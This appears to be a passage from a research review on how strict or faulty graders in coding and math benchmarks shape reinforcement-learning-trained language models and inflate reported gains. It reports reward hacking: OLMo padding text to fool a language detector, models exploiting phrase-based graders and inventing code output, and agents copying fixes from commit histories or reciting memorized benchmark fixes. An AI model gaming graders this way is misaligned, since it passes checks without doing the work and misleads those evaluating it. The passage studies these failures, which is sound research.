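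A model may also match the author's fix because it has memorized it. OpenAI reports that GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI had identified as almost impossible. To test for memorization, it had GPT-5 question three models about every task in the benchmark, for up to 15 turns, and told it to vary its approach. All three models reproduced specifics of some tasks. Given only a task's identifier, Gemini 3 Flash returned the description and the original fix, including the new pattern for valid usernames. Claude Opus 4.5 reproduced a programmer's comment word for word. This makes it harder to infer a grader's influence from benchmark scores, because a model that passes a strict test may have seen the original fix in training.

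OpenAI recommended SWE-bench Pro as a replacement but withdrew the recommendation after auditing it. According to OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, the best models' pass rate on the benchmark's 731 public tasks had risen from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. An automated filter looked at the prompts, the tests and the models' attempts and flagged 286 tasks. Agents then studied each flagged task inside its repository, where they could run the tests and check whether nearby code settled an apparent ambiguity. After several such passes, a researcher made the final judgement that 200 tasks (27.4% of the benchmark) were broken. In a separate review, five engineers checked each flagged task and found 249 broken (34.1%).

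These totals cover overly strict tests, prompts that omit requirements, prompts that mislead, and tests so thin that an incomplete fix passes. Thin tests were the main fault in 4.1% of the benchmark according to the agent review and in 9.4% according to the engineers. Subtracting them leaves 23% to 25% for the other three faults together, so overly strict tests affect at most about a quarter of the benchmark among the problems that OpenAI found. The 445 tasks that the filter didn't flag got no further review, and the filter relied partly on failed attempts, so it too could miss strict tests that models happen to pass.

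Signs of memorized solutions were rarer in SWE-bench Pro, where none of the models that OpenAI questioned could reproduce a complete fix. But an agent with access to a repository can sometimes look the fix up. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* reports that the benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis had already dropped the test because some models copied solutions from the projects' commit histories. In *Arctic-SWE*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026) found that Qwen3.8-27B took such a shortcut in 19 of 60 trials with the default setup. After they removed the later history and cut off the network, they found no shortcuts, and the share of solved trials fell from 65% to 50%. A copied fix has the same names and design choices as the original, even where the model would have chosen differently on its own.

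### Trying other correct fixes on training tasks

*Arctic-SWE* mainly studies tasks that developers use for training, so it bears more directly on what a policy learns. Liu and colleagues began with 21,099 tasks from three public datasets, R2E-Gym, SWE-rebench V2 and Scale-SWE. They kept the 17,861 tasks whose tests failed on the broken code and passed on the original fix. Dataset builders commonly stop at this check, which shows only that the tests can distinguish those two versions, not how they would treat any other fix.

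To find out how other fixes would score, Liu and colleagues had an agent running Qwen3.8-27B write some. The agent could see the original fix and the tests and could run commands. For each task, it wrote plausible but wrong patches and patches that fix the bug in a different way from the original, then scored them with the program that computes the reward in training. The tests were too loose if a wrong patch scored 1 and too strict if a correct but different patch scored 0.

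Of the 17,861 test suites, the agent judged 3,143 (17.6%) over-restrictive and 5,351 (30.0%) too loose. The over-restrictive share was 8% in R2E-Gym, 18% in Scale-SWE and 23% in SWE-rebench V2, even though the builders of SWE-rebench V2 had used language models to check for this fault by reading the tests and task descriptions. Liu and colleagues argue that detecting it requires running alternative patches, not just reading.

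One case concerns a management tool for Microsoft's Azure cloud. According to the bug report, the tool's help text did not mention an existing option for showing the configuration. The agent added the option to the text that the function `usage()` prints, and confirmed that a user who asks for help now sees it. The patch still scored 0. The original fix had also changed `usage()` to return the text as a string, and the test searches that returned string. The agent's version only prints the text, so the test fails. Nothing in the bug report indicates that `usage()` should return the text, and a user of the tool could not tell the two versions apart.

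Liu and colleagues handled a related group of 1,233 tasks differently. The tests in these tasks required visible, legitimate behavior that the description did not mention, so the agent added the requirement to the description and kept the task. For example, a bug report for Cookiecutter, a tool that generates project folders from templates, called for preserving existing files when a certain script fails. Two of the three deciding tests required the same protection when generation stops for another reason, so a patch that did only what the report described received no credit. Counting the over-restrictive suites as well, the tests required something missing from the original description in 24.5% of the tasks in this training material.

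A single model produced all these verdicts, and nobody reran its experiments independently, though the scores come from actual runs of the tests. The model may have mistaken a faulty patch for a correct one, which would inflate the 17.6%. It may also have failed to think of a correct patch that the tests reject, which would make that figure too low. Each task got only one verdict, so a test suite that was both too loose and too strict counts once.

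It is also unclear how much of the 17.6% is due to human programmers. More than half of the over-restrictive cases come from the Scale-SWE dataset, whose tests Liu and colleagues describe as written by people in one passage and by an agent in another.

### Checks that models write

Some mistakes in tests written by a language model are easy to find. Gupta and Joshi cite a study in which 61.9% of the tests a model wrote to repair weak suites were defective and rejected the reference solution. A developer can identify and discard such tests by running the reference solution. Tests that accept the reference solution but reject other correct solutions are harder to detect, because a developer needs another correct solution to expose them.

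*SpecGuardBench* (Zhong, Chen and colleagues, 2026) is a benchmark of 291 tasks from 13 Python projects. In each task, a coding agent receives one requirement in plain language, the project's code and a reference implementation. It then writes checks for the requirement and inputs to run them on. For example, one requirement from the astronomy library Astropy is that a certain function must raise a type error if its argument is not a string, a cosmology object or the empty value `None`. The agent is instructed to treat the requirement as the standard and is not told whether the reference implementation meets it.

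The alternatives come from how Zhong and colleagues built the tasks. They had Claude Opus 5 split the documentation of 30 software features into single requirements and write, for each one, a version of the code that violates only that requirement. They kept a version only if it passed the project's own tests, behaved differently from the original on at least some inputs, and was judged by a second model, GPT-5.6-sol, to violate only the intended requirement. Code that violates one requirement can therefore serve as a valid alternative for a neighboring one. For example, suppose a function must sort a list and leave the caller's copy unchanged. A version that sorts correctly but alters the caller's copy is faulty, but a check for sorting alone should accept it.

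Two of the authors reviewed 50 tasks by hand, and their joint judgement agreed with the automatic procedure on 98% of them. However, each of these alternatives has a real fault outside the assigned requirement, so a competent programmer would not submit it. An agent that rejects one has checked more than that requirement, but the feature's documentation may ask for the extra behaviour. The false alarm rate therefore measures how often checks go beyond the assigned requirement, and it could differ considerably from the rate at which fully correct solutions fail.

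Zhong and colleagues tested four agents, each a model with a program that lets it edit files and run commands. They call a set of checks faithful if it rejects the faulty version and accepts the original code and every valid alternative. The checks were faithful on 45% to 63% of tasks. The checks rejected at least one version that met the requirement on 15.1% of tasks with GLM-5.3, 20.6% with Claude Opus 5, 23.0% with GPT-5.6-sol and 26.8% with DeepSeek-V4-Pro.

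The paper supports the sentence above for only two of the three agents. The step limit made no difference for GPT-5.6-sol and hardly changed the faithfulness of Claude Opus 5's checks, but GLM-5.3 raised fewer false alarms with 80 steps than with 50.

### What happened with a faulty reference

Zhong and colleagues reran the agents on the same 100 tasks to find out where the extra demands come from. They kept the requirement and the instructions the same but showed the agents the faulty version as the reference. In the table, the number before each arrow is the percentage of tasks when the agents saw the correct reference, and the number after it is the percentage when they saw the faulty one.

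| Model | Rejects the faulty version | Rejects the original, correct code | Any false alarm | Faithful |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6-sol | 83 → 78 | 4 → 29 | 21 → 37 | 65 → 46 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 66 → 33 | 4 → 31 | 19 → 38 | 52 → 21 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 70 → 67 | 15 → 41 | 23 → 48 | 52 → 28 |
| GLM-5.3 | 75 → 44 | 0 → 12 | 12 → 24 | 68 → 39 |

When the agents were shown a different reference in place of the original, correct code, faithfulness fell by 19 to 31 points and every agent rejected the original far more often. The agents were therefore not deriving their checks from the requirement alone. Claude Opus 5's checks in particular sometimes accepted the faulty version and rejected the correct one, as one would expect if they copied whatever implementation the agent was shown.

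Copying explains some of the four results better than others. Zhong and colleagues examined how each agent responded when its own checks rejected the reference. Claude Opus 5 and GLM-5.3 nearly always concluded that the checks were wrong and changed them, so they often ended up accepting the fault. GPT-5.6-sol and DeepSeek-V4-Pro nearly always concluded that the implementation was wrong. They still caught the fault about as often as before, but their checks also included demands that the requirement did not justify, and these now led them to reject the correct code as well.

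Both patterns could come from how agents filter their checks. An agent that writes too many checks can run them against a correct reference and remove those that fail, but this keeps every unnecessary check that the reference happens to pass. With a faulty reference, the filter either removes the wrong checks or stops working because the agent expects the reference to fail. If this explanation is right, an agent's checks end up fitting the reference even if it doesn't copy the reference deliberately.

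Pipelines that produce training tasks use the same filter. *Envs-FORGE*, for instance, admits a task only if its reference solution gets full reward. With the correct reference, the checks in the 100-task subset rejected that reference on 0% to 15% of tasks, all of which a developer would catch. Subtracting these from the false alarms leaves 8% to 17% of tasks that would enter the training pool because the checks accepted the reference and rejected only an alternative.

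Liu and colleagues had a model add stricter tests to 4,909 of the suites that were too loose, and told it not to test private helper functions or the original fix's wording. The final check before training left a similar gap. It ran only the original fix and the broken code, so it could not detect a new test that rejects other correct fixes.

### From rejection rates to habits

An audit can show that a grader withholds reward from certain correct work, but not that training on that grader changed a model. For instance, a model that always answers in fractions loses no reward under a checker that rejects the correct decimal answer 0.028672.

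Rejection rates also do not show whether the rejections consistently favor one convention. A checker that fails every conversion between fractions and decimals favors whichever form the answer key uses, so its effect depends on how the keys are written. Likewise, the 17.6% figure for over-restrictive test suites in *Arctic-SWE* covers both demands that recur across projects and demands that matter for a single task, such as the string that `usage()` must return.

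Liu and colleagues compared a policy trained on 7,500 tasks that had passed their audit with one trained on the same number of tasks, most of which had failed it. The policy trained on the passing tasks solved more of SWE-bench Verified at all five points of comparison. However, the failed tasks included loose tests as well as strict ones, so the gap does not isolate the effect of strictness. The comparison also looked at how many tasks each policy solved, and a policy could have picked up the habits of whoever wrote the strict tests without this affecting that number.

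## Training experiments with a known preference in the grader

Experimenters who choose the grader's preference themselves can isolate the effect of strictness, which the *Arctic-SWE* comparison cannot do. They know which correct answers lose their reward, and can count how often the policy writes them before and after training. Most experiments of this kind use small models and arithmetic.

### Rejecting a symbol or a language

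Egashira and colleagues trained Qwen3-1.7B-Base and OLMo3-7B on sums such as 332.419 − 993.538 + 740.756, which a program can always answer correctly. The prompt asked for the answer in a box. They used DAPO, a variant of GRPO, with four attempts per question and 500 updates. They planted errors in a correct grader, one per run.

One faulty grader rejected correct answers that contained `\[`, the LaTeX command that starts a formula on its own line. This imposes a convention in the strict sense, because the prompt doesn't mention the command and models trained with the correct grader often use it. Another grader rejected correct answers without the command. The table shows the percentage of new sums that each trained model solved at the first attempt. Before training, Qwen solved 20.6% and OLMo solved 16.2%.

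| Grader used in training | Qwen3-1.7B-Base | OLMo3-7B |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | 85.6 | 93.5 |
| Rejects correct answers with `\[` | 85.2 | 93.0 |
| Rejects correct answers without `\[` | 85.1 | 84.6 |
| Rejects half of the correct answers at random | 84.1 | 80.0 |
| Accepts wrong answers within 10% of the right one | 69.2 | 54.3 |
| Accepts anything containing "Certainly" | 64.3 | 54.3 |
| Accepts anything containing "python" | 0.6 | 2.0 |

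When the grader rejected `\[`, the models first stopped using the command and then learned the arithmetic about as well as with a correct grader. OLMo did much better than it did with random rejections, which a model cannot learn to avoid. When the grader required the command, OLMo finished nine points below its result with a correct grader, which is odd because models often use the command anyway. Egashira and colleagues class both cases as delayed learning, but that is right for OLMo only if more training would close the gap.

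They also tried a grader that rejected every answer that a language detector classified as English. At the start, almost no correct answer earned a reward. Qwen learned to answer in Chinese, and its arithmetic then improved. OLMo kept writing English but added repeated words that made the detector misclassify the text, which is presumably not what someone who wanted answers in another language would have intended. A policy learns what the grader accepts, which can differ from what the grader's author prefers.

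Egashira and colleagues conclude that systematic false negatives have much the same effect as random ones. This is roughly true of accuracy, but not of the language Qwen answered in.

The broad patterns held across three random seeds, two other training algorithms and a larger model, OLMo3-32B, so they don't seem peculiar to very small models. However, Egashira and colleagues tested the trained models only on the same kind of sum, so it is unknown whether Qwen would also have answered a history question in Chinese.

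### Rewarding a phrase

The graders in the last three rows of the table give false positives. With the "Certainly" grader, the models learned to open with "Certainly!" and then mostly reasoned correctly. But because the word alone guaranteed a reward, they had little left to learn from, and their accuracy levelled off. With the "python" grader, they wrote code-like text and made up its output. In one example, the model gave −33.054 for the sum above, when the correct answer is 79.637.

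To explain why one word did so much more harm than the other, Egashira and colleagues define the conditional advantage of a pattern $t$:

$$C(t) = \frac{1}{|S_t|}\sum_{y_i \in S_t} A^*(y_i)$$

Here $S_t$ is the set of outputs that contain the pattern, and $A^*(y_i)$ is the advantage that output $y_i$ would get from a correct grader. Suppose two of four attempts at an arithmetic problem are right, so right answers have an advantage of +1 and wrong ones −1. If a phrase appears in both right answers and one wrong one, its conditional advantage is (1 + 1 − 1)/3, or about 0.33. A positive value means answers with the phrase tend to be better than average.

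The experiments tested this idea on about 60 three-word phrases that each appeared in 5% to 15% of OLMo's outputs, with a separate model trained to exploit each phrase. Rewarding "to the result", which had a conditional advantage of 0.27, made the model use the phrase at every addition, and its true accuracy levelled off at 68%. Rewarding "reason step by", which had a conditional advantage of −0.13, made the model repeat the prompt instead of answering, and accuracy fell to 2%. "Let me verify" had a similar negative conditional advantage but started out half as common. It did not spread, and accuracy reached 89%.

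This suggests that a policy is likely to pick up habits found in reference solutions. Such habits usually accompany correct work, so their conditional advantage is probably positive or close to zero, and training can spread them without visible damage. The analogy to a strict grader is imperfect because these graders also rewarded wrong answers that contained the phrase, whereas a strict grader typically rewards only correct answers in the right form.

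A model also has to show a habit before a grader can reward it. Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, a model already trained to follow instructions, never wrote "python" during its run with the "python" grader, and it learned almost exactly as it did with the correct grader.

Egashira and colleagues then alternated a faulty grader with a correct one. In runs where accuracy had levelled off, using the correct grader for one update in ten was enough to restore most of the progress. The "python" run still collapsed at that rate, and needed the correct grader at every second update to avoid collapse. In most cases, however, the models learned to combine the rewarded pattern with correct reasoning, which both graders rewarded.

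This matters for training sets with many authors. Fair graders ignore an opening "Certainly!" rather than penalize it, so a minority of them can restore accuracy and still leave the habit in place. A habit that conflicts with correct work is easier to remove. When the faulty grader rewarded "python" only half the time, the models no longer exploited it.

### Asking for a different format after training

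*Learned Reporting Preferences in RLVR Can Conflict with the Current Request* (Chang, Zhang and Wu, 2026) tests whether a trained format persists when the user asks for another. Chang and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on GSM8K, a set of school word problems. In one version of the training, the prompt asked for the final answer after the marker `####`, and the grader accepted only correct answers in that place. In the other, both the prompt and the grader required it in a box. They then gave each trained model both kinds of request, which they call a crossed evaluation.

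They repeated the pair of training runs with five random seeds, using 100 GRPO updates per run and no KL penalty. Before training, the model put a number after `####` in 95.5% of its responses when asked to. The table gives this percentage after training, measured on 1,319 test problems and counting both right and wrong numbers.

| Seed | Trained with `####` | Trained with boxes |
|---|---|---|
| 83 | 99.7 | 60.1 |
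| 84 | 99.8 | 25.6 |
| 85 | 99.7 | 98.0 |
| 86 | 99.9 | 59.5 |
| 87 | 99.9 | 21.1 |

In four of the five runs, training with boxes made the model much worse at following a request to mark its answer with `####`, which it had almost always done before. Of the 3,082 responses in these four runs that omitted the marker, 3,071 contained a box instead.

These figures understate how often the model used boxes, because the request did not forbid them and a response with both formats counts as following it. The starting model gave the `####` answer without a box in 1,197 of its 1,319 responses. After boxed training with seed 83, it did so in only 75, and another 718 had both formats. The trained model used boxes almost automatically.

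The wording of the request was not the cause. Chang and colleagues tried two paraphrases on 300 of the problems, and each time the same four runs got worse and the run with seed 85 improved. The variation between runs is harder to explain. The runs used the same starting model, settings and questions, and differed only in the random seed. Yet the effect ranged from a loss of 74 points to a gain of 2.5, and an experiment that used only seed 85 would have found no conflict.

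The effect was also one-sided. Models trained with `####` still used a box at least 99.5% of the time when asked for one. This is probably because Qwen already tended to box its answers, so boxed training strengthened an existing habit, while `####` training added a less familiar format alongside it. If so, the risk is greatest when the model already shares the grader's author's preference, because training then does little to preserve the alternative.

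Chang and colleagues found no such conflict with a second pair of formats. They trained OLMo-2-7B-Instruct to report answers in JSON or XML, two common data formats that it already produced on request about 98% of the time. Across three seeds, neither kind of training made the model worse at using the other format. Because both the model and the formats had changed, it is unclear which change prevented the conflict.

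### When a learned format damages the answer

The models trained with `####` followed requests for that marker almost perfectly, but the training had a side effect that appeared when Chang and colleagues tested them on MATH-500, a harder set of problems whose answers can be negative, fractional or symbolic. GSM8K answers are whole numbers, so a model trained on it can always write plain digits after the marker without losing reward.

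The model trained with seed 83 carried this habit over to MATH-500. On the 180 problems whose answer was not a non-negative whole number, it wrote plain digits after the marker 159 times, up from 3 before training. The number of correct answers after the marker fell from 87 to 13. In one response, the model boxed −50 and then wrote 50 after `####`. In another, it boxed the complex number 6 + 9i and then wrote 69.

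Chang and colleagues chose this analysis after seeing the data and ran it for only one seed, but it shows how a pattern in the answer key can become a convention that nobody intended. The grader for `####` could read a minus sign, so the habit seems to come from the training answers rather than the grader's code, and an audit of that code would not have found it.

### What a strict score counts as progress

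The same experiments show how learning a format can look like getting better at mathematics. Chang and colleagues scored responses in two ways. The strict reading takes the first number after `####`. The lenient reading does the same, but uses the last number in the response if no number follows `####`.

After training with `####`, Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct rose from 11.1% to 75.4% on the strict reading and from 70.7% to 75.4% on the lenient reading. The format gain is the part of a reported improvement that disappears when one extractor reads both models' answers wherever they appear. It accounts for 59.7 points of the 64.3-point improvement on the strict reading, leaving 4.6.

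The size of a format gain depends on how well the starting model already matches the grader. Rewording the prompt raised the untrained model's strict score from 11.1% to 54.4% and reduced the later strict gain from training to about 20 points. When Chang and colleagues trained the same model with boxed answers, a format it already used, the strict score rose by only 6.9 points. Their larger Qwen model, trained with `####`, gained about 14 points on the strict score and nothing on the lenient one.

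A lenient extractor can also misread a response, so Chang and colleagues had people judge 625 responses from three of the experiments. For the 1.5B Qwen model, the human labels imply an improvement of 2 to 5 points, but allowing for sampling error widens the range to between −27 and +30 points. The labels therefore don't establish whether the model's mathematics improved, though they do show that the strict score exaggerates any improvement by at least 34 points.

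Short training favors this result because models learn format quickly. When Chang and colleagues extended one run of the 1.5B model from 100 to 300 updates, the lenient gain grew from 1.7 to 5.2 points, while the format gain stayed large. Experiments that stop after 100 updates therefore probably overstate how much of what reinforcement learning teaches is format, though not necessarily the format habit itself.

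### Which internal features grow

Du, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?*, looked for the same division between format and mathematics inside a model. They used a sparse autoencoder, a separate network that represents a model's internal activity using a few features from a large set. Researchers can often tell what a feature represents by checking which words activate it. Du and colleagues trained a single autoencoder with 12,288 features on the starting model and all its later checkpoints, so that each feature kept the same meaning throughout.

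The model was Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct. The grader rewarded an answer only if it was correct and appeared in a box or between two answer tags. Over 600 updates, only about ten features changed a lot, mostly near the model's output. The features that grew responded to arithmetic operators, the edges of LaTeX formulas, paragraph breaks and the start of a new step. Those that shrank responded to the people, objects and units in the problem or to connecting text. About 86% of the growth happened in the first 50 updates.

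To test whether these features caused the higher scores, Du and colleagues used a technique called steering, adding the features to the starting model's activity while it wrote, without training it. In the table, "wrapper" means a box or a pair of answer tags, and all figures are percentages.

| Measure | Starting model | Steered model | Trained model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct and in the wrapper | 5.0 | 19.2 | 17.5 |
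| Correct in any format | 27.5 | 33.3 | 30.8 |
| Uses the wrapper | 9.2 | 60.0 | 53.3 |

Steering reproduced the whole gain in strict accuracy, although Du and colleagues' abstract gives the recovered share as around 80%. The confidence intervals are wide (13% to 27% for the steered model's strict score), so the steered model's small advantage over the trained model could be due to chance. Adding random directions did not have the same effect. Du and colleagues describe one problem where the starting model reached the correct answer, 7, but left out the tags. After training, it did essentially the same arithmetic and included the tags.

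Putting a few worked examples in the prompt had a similar effect. On GSM8K, they raised the untrained model's accuracy from 39.6% to 74.8%, close to the trained model's 76.0% without examples. On the harder MATH-500, they raised it from 36.0% to 45.2%, compared with 61.4% after training, so examples provided only part of the gain from training. Longer training also improved more than format. Another 2,000 updates raised accuracy with answers accepted in any format from 30.0% to 40.8%, and the model then used the wrapper in 98.3% of its responses.

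The grader required a wrapper, but most of the growing features concern things it did not check, such as paragraph breaks and operators, so they may not reflect its preferences. These features may have grown because they help with arithmetic, or because reinforcement learning strengthened a style that the model already had. Du and colleagues did not train a comparison model with a grader that accepts answers anywhere, so their results can't separate these explanations.

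In one of their runs, a heavily trained model learned a habit that did not spread beyond its training prompts, unlike the boxes in Chang and colleagues' experiment. On those prompts, it shortened its responses from 205 tokens to 9, eventually writing only an answer in its tags, and still earned high rewards. On GSM8K and MATH-500, it continued to write solutions of normal length.

### Rewards that ignore the answer

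In *Spurious Rewards*, Shao, Li and colleagues (2025) rewarded Qwen2.5-Math-7B for any response that contained a boxed answer, right or wrong, and its MATH-500 score rose by 13.8 points. The score rose by 29.1 points with correct grading and by 21.4 with random rewards. The gain from the format reward is surprising if graders can teach format separately from mathematics, because a reward for format alone should then change only the form of answers.

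Part of the gain from the format reward may come from a low starting score. Chandak, Goel and Prabhu, who reviewed these and similar claims, argue that a trained model should at least beat the untrained model when the latter is given a few worked examples. They quote an earlier figure of 16.4 points for the gain from the format reward. Graphcore's *Spurious Rewards*, a summary of the paper, lists that gain as about zero after adjustment. A follow-up post, *Spurious Rewards and Spurious Prompts*, reports that one irrelevant prompt raised the same model's score by 19.4% over Qwen's default prompt. If changing the prompt can raise the score this much without training, a gain of 13.8 points is weak evidence of new ability.

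Format correction does not explain all of the gains, however. Shao and colleagues list a gain of 26.0 points for training on a single problem, a method from *Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning in Large Language Models with One Training Example* (2025). Chang and colleagues cite that paper for gains beyond format correction. A model can learn little mathematics from one problem repeated many times, so these gains probably draw on skills it already had.

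A reward for format alone can make a less capable model much less accurate. In a single run that trained Qwen2.5-0.5B-Instruct on 100 problems, use of the required tags rose from 44% to 100% while accuracy fell from 23% to 2.5%.

The random rewards matter most for the question of cause because they favor no format. The conference abstract of *Spurious Rewards* attributes their effect to clipping, a part of GRPO that limits how far one update can change a probability. According to the abstract, clipping introduces a bias that can amplify behaviors already common before training. *Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026) instead attributes gains of this kind to memorized answers, but it counts a question as leaked if a model got it wrong before training and right afterwards, which assumes much of its conclusion. Under either explanation, a model's habits can change without any preference in the grader.

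### Changing only what the grader accepts

Chang and colleagues ran a control that can separate such changes from the grader's influence. Using SmolLM2-1.7B-Instruct, they again trained one model with prompts asking for `####` and another with prompts asking for a box. They then repeated the training with a grader that rewarded correct answers with or without the requested marker. The starting model, problem order and training settings stayed the same.

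To measure attachment to a format, they compared the two models under each request. For the `####` request, they subtracted the percentage of responses with that marker from the box-trained model from the percentage from the `####`-trained model. They did the reverse for the box request and added the two differences:

$$I = (P_{H,h} - P_{B,h}) + (P_{B,b} - P_{H,b})$$

The capital letter shows the format used in training, and the small letter shows the format requested. H and h stand for `####`, and B and b stand for the box. A value of zero means training on a format gave no overall advantage in producing it on request.

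$I$ was 64.1 points with the strict grader and −6.5 points with the grader that needed no marker. The prompts and the amount of reinforcement learning were the same in both cases, so within this experiment the strict grader caused the attachment.

It is less clear how far this extends, because the control used a single seed and the Qwen runs show that the seed can matter a lot. SmolLM2 also followed the two requests only 29% and 17% of the time before training, so the control shows how a strict grader can create a format preference but doesn't test whether it destroys an existing ability to follow other requests. Qwen2.5-7B did have large losses of that kind, but Chang and colleagues did not repeat those runs with a grader that accepted any format.

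They removed the marker requirement for Qwen2.5-1.5B, but measured scores there and not attachment. The strict gain, averaged over three seeds, fell from 62.7 points to 7.3, with individual runs ranging from a loss of 10 points to a gain of 22. Without pressure from the grader, the model sometimes drifted toward the marker and sometimes away from it, roughly as one would expect if only chance and the prompt affected the choice.

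All these reinforcement learning runs stated the required format in the prompt, but the conventions of most concern are those that prompts leave out. The closest test of an unstated format used supervised training, in which a model imitates written solutions. Chang and colleagues made two copies of 7,377 worked solutions that differed only in the final marker, and the training prompts did not mention a format. In all three seeds, the model trained on `####` never gave a correct answer in a box when asked for one, although more than half of its responses contained correct answers under the lenient reading. The model trained on boxes almost always ignored requests for `####`.

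This attachment to the format is stronger than in any of the Qwen2.5-7B runs. The reason may be that the prompts never connected the format to a request, so the model had no chance to learn that the request should determine the format. If the same holds for reinforcement learning, unstated conventions would persist more than stated ones. But the two methods could differ here, because imitation trains a model on every token of a chosen solution, while a reward only selects among answers the model already writes.

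## Re-scoring released models: gains that depend on where the answer is written

Chang and colleagues trained their own models, so they knew which format each grader had rewarded. Released models usually come with less information, often just a benchmark score from before reinforcement learning and another from after it. Typically, a program computes those scores by extracting answers from the model's text. If that program requires the same format as the training grader, learning the format raises the score just as better answers would. Researchers can check for this without training a model by scoring the same saved outputs twice, once with the format requirement and once without it.

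### What an answer extractor does

*Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) includes a short answer extractor for mathematics. It takes the contents of the last box in the response. If there is no box, it looks for "final answer" followed by a colon or an equals sign, and then for "answer" followed by either. The response scores 1 if the extracted text matches the key exactly and 0 otherwise, including when the extractor finds nothing.

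*Same Answer, New Box* (Lyu, 2026) gives two outputs that such a program would score differently. The question, from the multiple-choice science test ARC-Challenge, asks for a runner's average speed. Qwen2.5-7B, the base model, ends with "The correct answer is B) 5 m/s." A model trained from it by reinforcement learning, from the open release SimpleRL-Zoo, ends with "Anna's average speed is" and a box containing B. Both answers are right, but the extractor above would accept the box and find no answer in the base model's sentence, because "answer is" contains neither a colon nor an equals sign.

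The same code listing adds a reward for format, with 0.3 for any answer the extractor can find and 0.2 if the response contains "Step" or "Therefore". A wrong answer in a box, introduced by "Therefore", earns 0.5, while a correct answer worded like the base model's earns at most 0.2.

In their steering experiments, Du and colleagues found that strict accuracy equaled accuracy in any format multiplied by the share of responses in the required format, to within 2.5 percentage points. By this rule, a model that answers 60% of questions correctly and boxes 30% of its answers would have a strict score of about 18%. If training raised the boxing rate to 70% without making any more answers correct, the strict score would rise 24 points to 42%.

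### Splitting a reported gain

Lyu measures this effect on released models using two kinds of extractor. Lyu copied the harness extractors from public evaluation or training code, and wrote the fixed extractor. The fixed extractor accepts an option letter in a box, after "the answer is" or "Answer:", alone on a line, or after "option" or "choice". If it finds no letter in these places, it counts the answer as wrong, and this rule is the same for every model.

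Let $A_h$ be a model's accuracy as scored by the harness extractor, and $A_f$ its accuracy as scored by the fixed one. The reported gain $G_h$ and the fixed-extractor gain $G_f$ are then

$$G_h = A_h(\text{trained}) - A_h(\text{base}), \qquad G_f = A_f(\text{trained}) - A_f(\text{base})$$

The format gain is $G_h - G_f$, and the format share is the format gain divided by $G_h$. On 500 ARC-Challenge questions, reinforcement learning raised measured accuracy by 30.6 points when the extractor looked only in boxes. With the fixed extractor, the gain on the same outputs was 9.8 points, so the format gain is 20.8 points and the format share is 68%.

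Even a gain of 9.8 points is probably too high. The fixed extractor found no answer in 56 of the base model's 500 outputs, but in 7 of the trained model's. In most of those 56, the base model had written both the letter and the text of its chosen option on a separate line, a format the fixed extractor doesn't accept. An extractor from the Qwen2.5-Math project, which also searches the text for letters, found the correct letter in 43 of them. That raises the base model's accuracy from 78.4% to 87.0% and leaves a gain of 1.0 point.

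The table shows the gain that each extractor reports on these 500 questions, from identical outputs.

| Extractor | Where it looks | Gain in points |
|---|---|---|
| MATH evaluation code | Last box only | +30.6 |
| Open-Reasoner-Zero | Last box; otherwise returns the whole response | +30.6 |
| Fixed extractor | Box, then stated answers in the text | +9.8 |
| Qwen2.5-Math | Box, then any option letter in the text | +1.0 |
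| simple-evals | A line of the form "Answer: B" | −1.8 |

Disagreements of this size are common. Across 112 combinations of model pair, benchmark and prompt, the highest and lowest gains measured with harness extractors differed by a median of 15 points. Part of this difference comes from simple-evals, an OpenAI collection of evaluation code, which looks for an "Answer:" line that Lyu's prompts do not request. Without its extractors, the median difference is still about 10 points.

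### Four pairs of 7B models

Lyu looked for released models whose developers had applied reinforcement learning directly to a public base model, without first training it to imitate written solutions. The main study covers seven pairs of base and trained models, eight benchmarks with up to 500 questions each, and two prompts. One prompt asks for a single letter in a box, and the other adds no request about format.

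The main result comes from three multiple-choice benchmarks outside mathematics, ARC-Challenge, the general-knowledge test MMLU, and its harder successor MMLU-Pro. Lyu kept only comparisons with a clearly positive reported gain, where the fixed extractor found answers in at least half of each model's outputs and at similar rates for both models. This left 46 comparisons from four pairs of models, all with about 7 billion parameters. The average gain was 22.5 points as reported and 4.0 points with the fixed extractor. Across the pooled comparisons, format gain made up 82% of the reported gain, with a 95% confidence interval of 77% to 87%.

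Keeping only large reported gains could inflate this share, because the format gain is part of the reported gain. Over all 100 comparisons that the fixed extractor could read, the average reported gain falls to 7.5 points and the fixed-extractor gain to 1.6, but the format share is still 79%. Leaving out four comparisons with no reported gain lowers the share to 75%. The selection therefore affects the size of the gain much more than the share that comes from format.

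The fixed extractor could make mistakes, so Lyu had two language models read 2,720 of the responses, with a third to settle disagreements. They saw the question and the options, but not the answer key or which model had written the response. Based on their readings, the format share was 77%. They found an answer that the fixed extractor had missed in about a tenth of the responses, and those answers were more often correct when a trained model had written them.

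Lyu set in advance how close the two measures had to be to count as agreement, and the check was inconclusive by that rule. No person has read the responses. But the confidence interval for the readers' estimate runs from 70% to 85%, so most of the reported gain on these outputs is format gain by either method.

### From the text into the box

The format gain arises because the trained models put their answers in a box more often. Among multiple-choice outputs in which the fixed extractor found an answer, a box appeared in 26.6% of those from the base models and 58.3% of those from the trained models. The base models stated nearly all their other answers in the text. The difference remains on questions where neither model hit the length limit (34.7% and 81.9%), so responses cut off before reaching a box don't explain it.

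On free-form mathematics, both the base and the trained models boxed 96% to 97% of their readable answers, and the box-only extractors showed almost no format gain. The base models already boxed their mathematical answers, and reinforcement learning seems to have extended that habit to science and general-knowledge questions, which the training grader never scored.

This is evidence that a format can spread beyond the tasks on which the grader rewarded it, although two of the model pairs were always told to use the format. Both are built on Qwen2.5-Math-7B, whose default system message (a standing instruction placed before the user's question) requests a boxed answer, and Lyu kept that message. Qwen2.5-7B provides clearer evidence. On MMLU with no request for a box, its trained successor gains 44.8 points under the box-only extractor but 3.0 under the fixed extractor. The trained model must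 therefore have boxed the correct letter on at least 44.8% of the questions without being asked.

These results don't show that the trained models lost the ability to answer in other ways. The simple-evals extractor gave trained models a score of exactly 0% in 14 of the 25 comparisons where the fixed extractor could read both models' answers, but the prompts never asked for the line that simple-evals expects. A fair test would ask the trained model for that line and count how often it complies, as Chang and colleagues did with their two markers.

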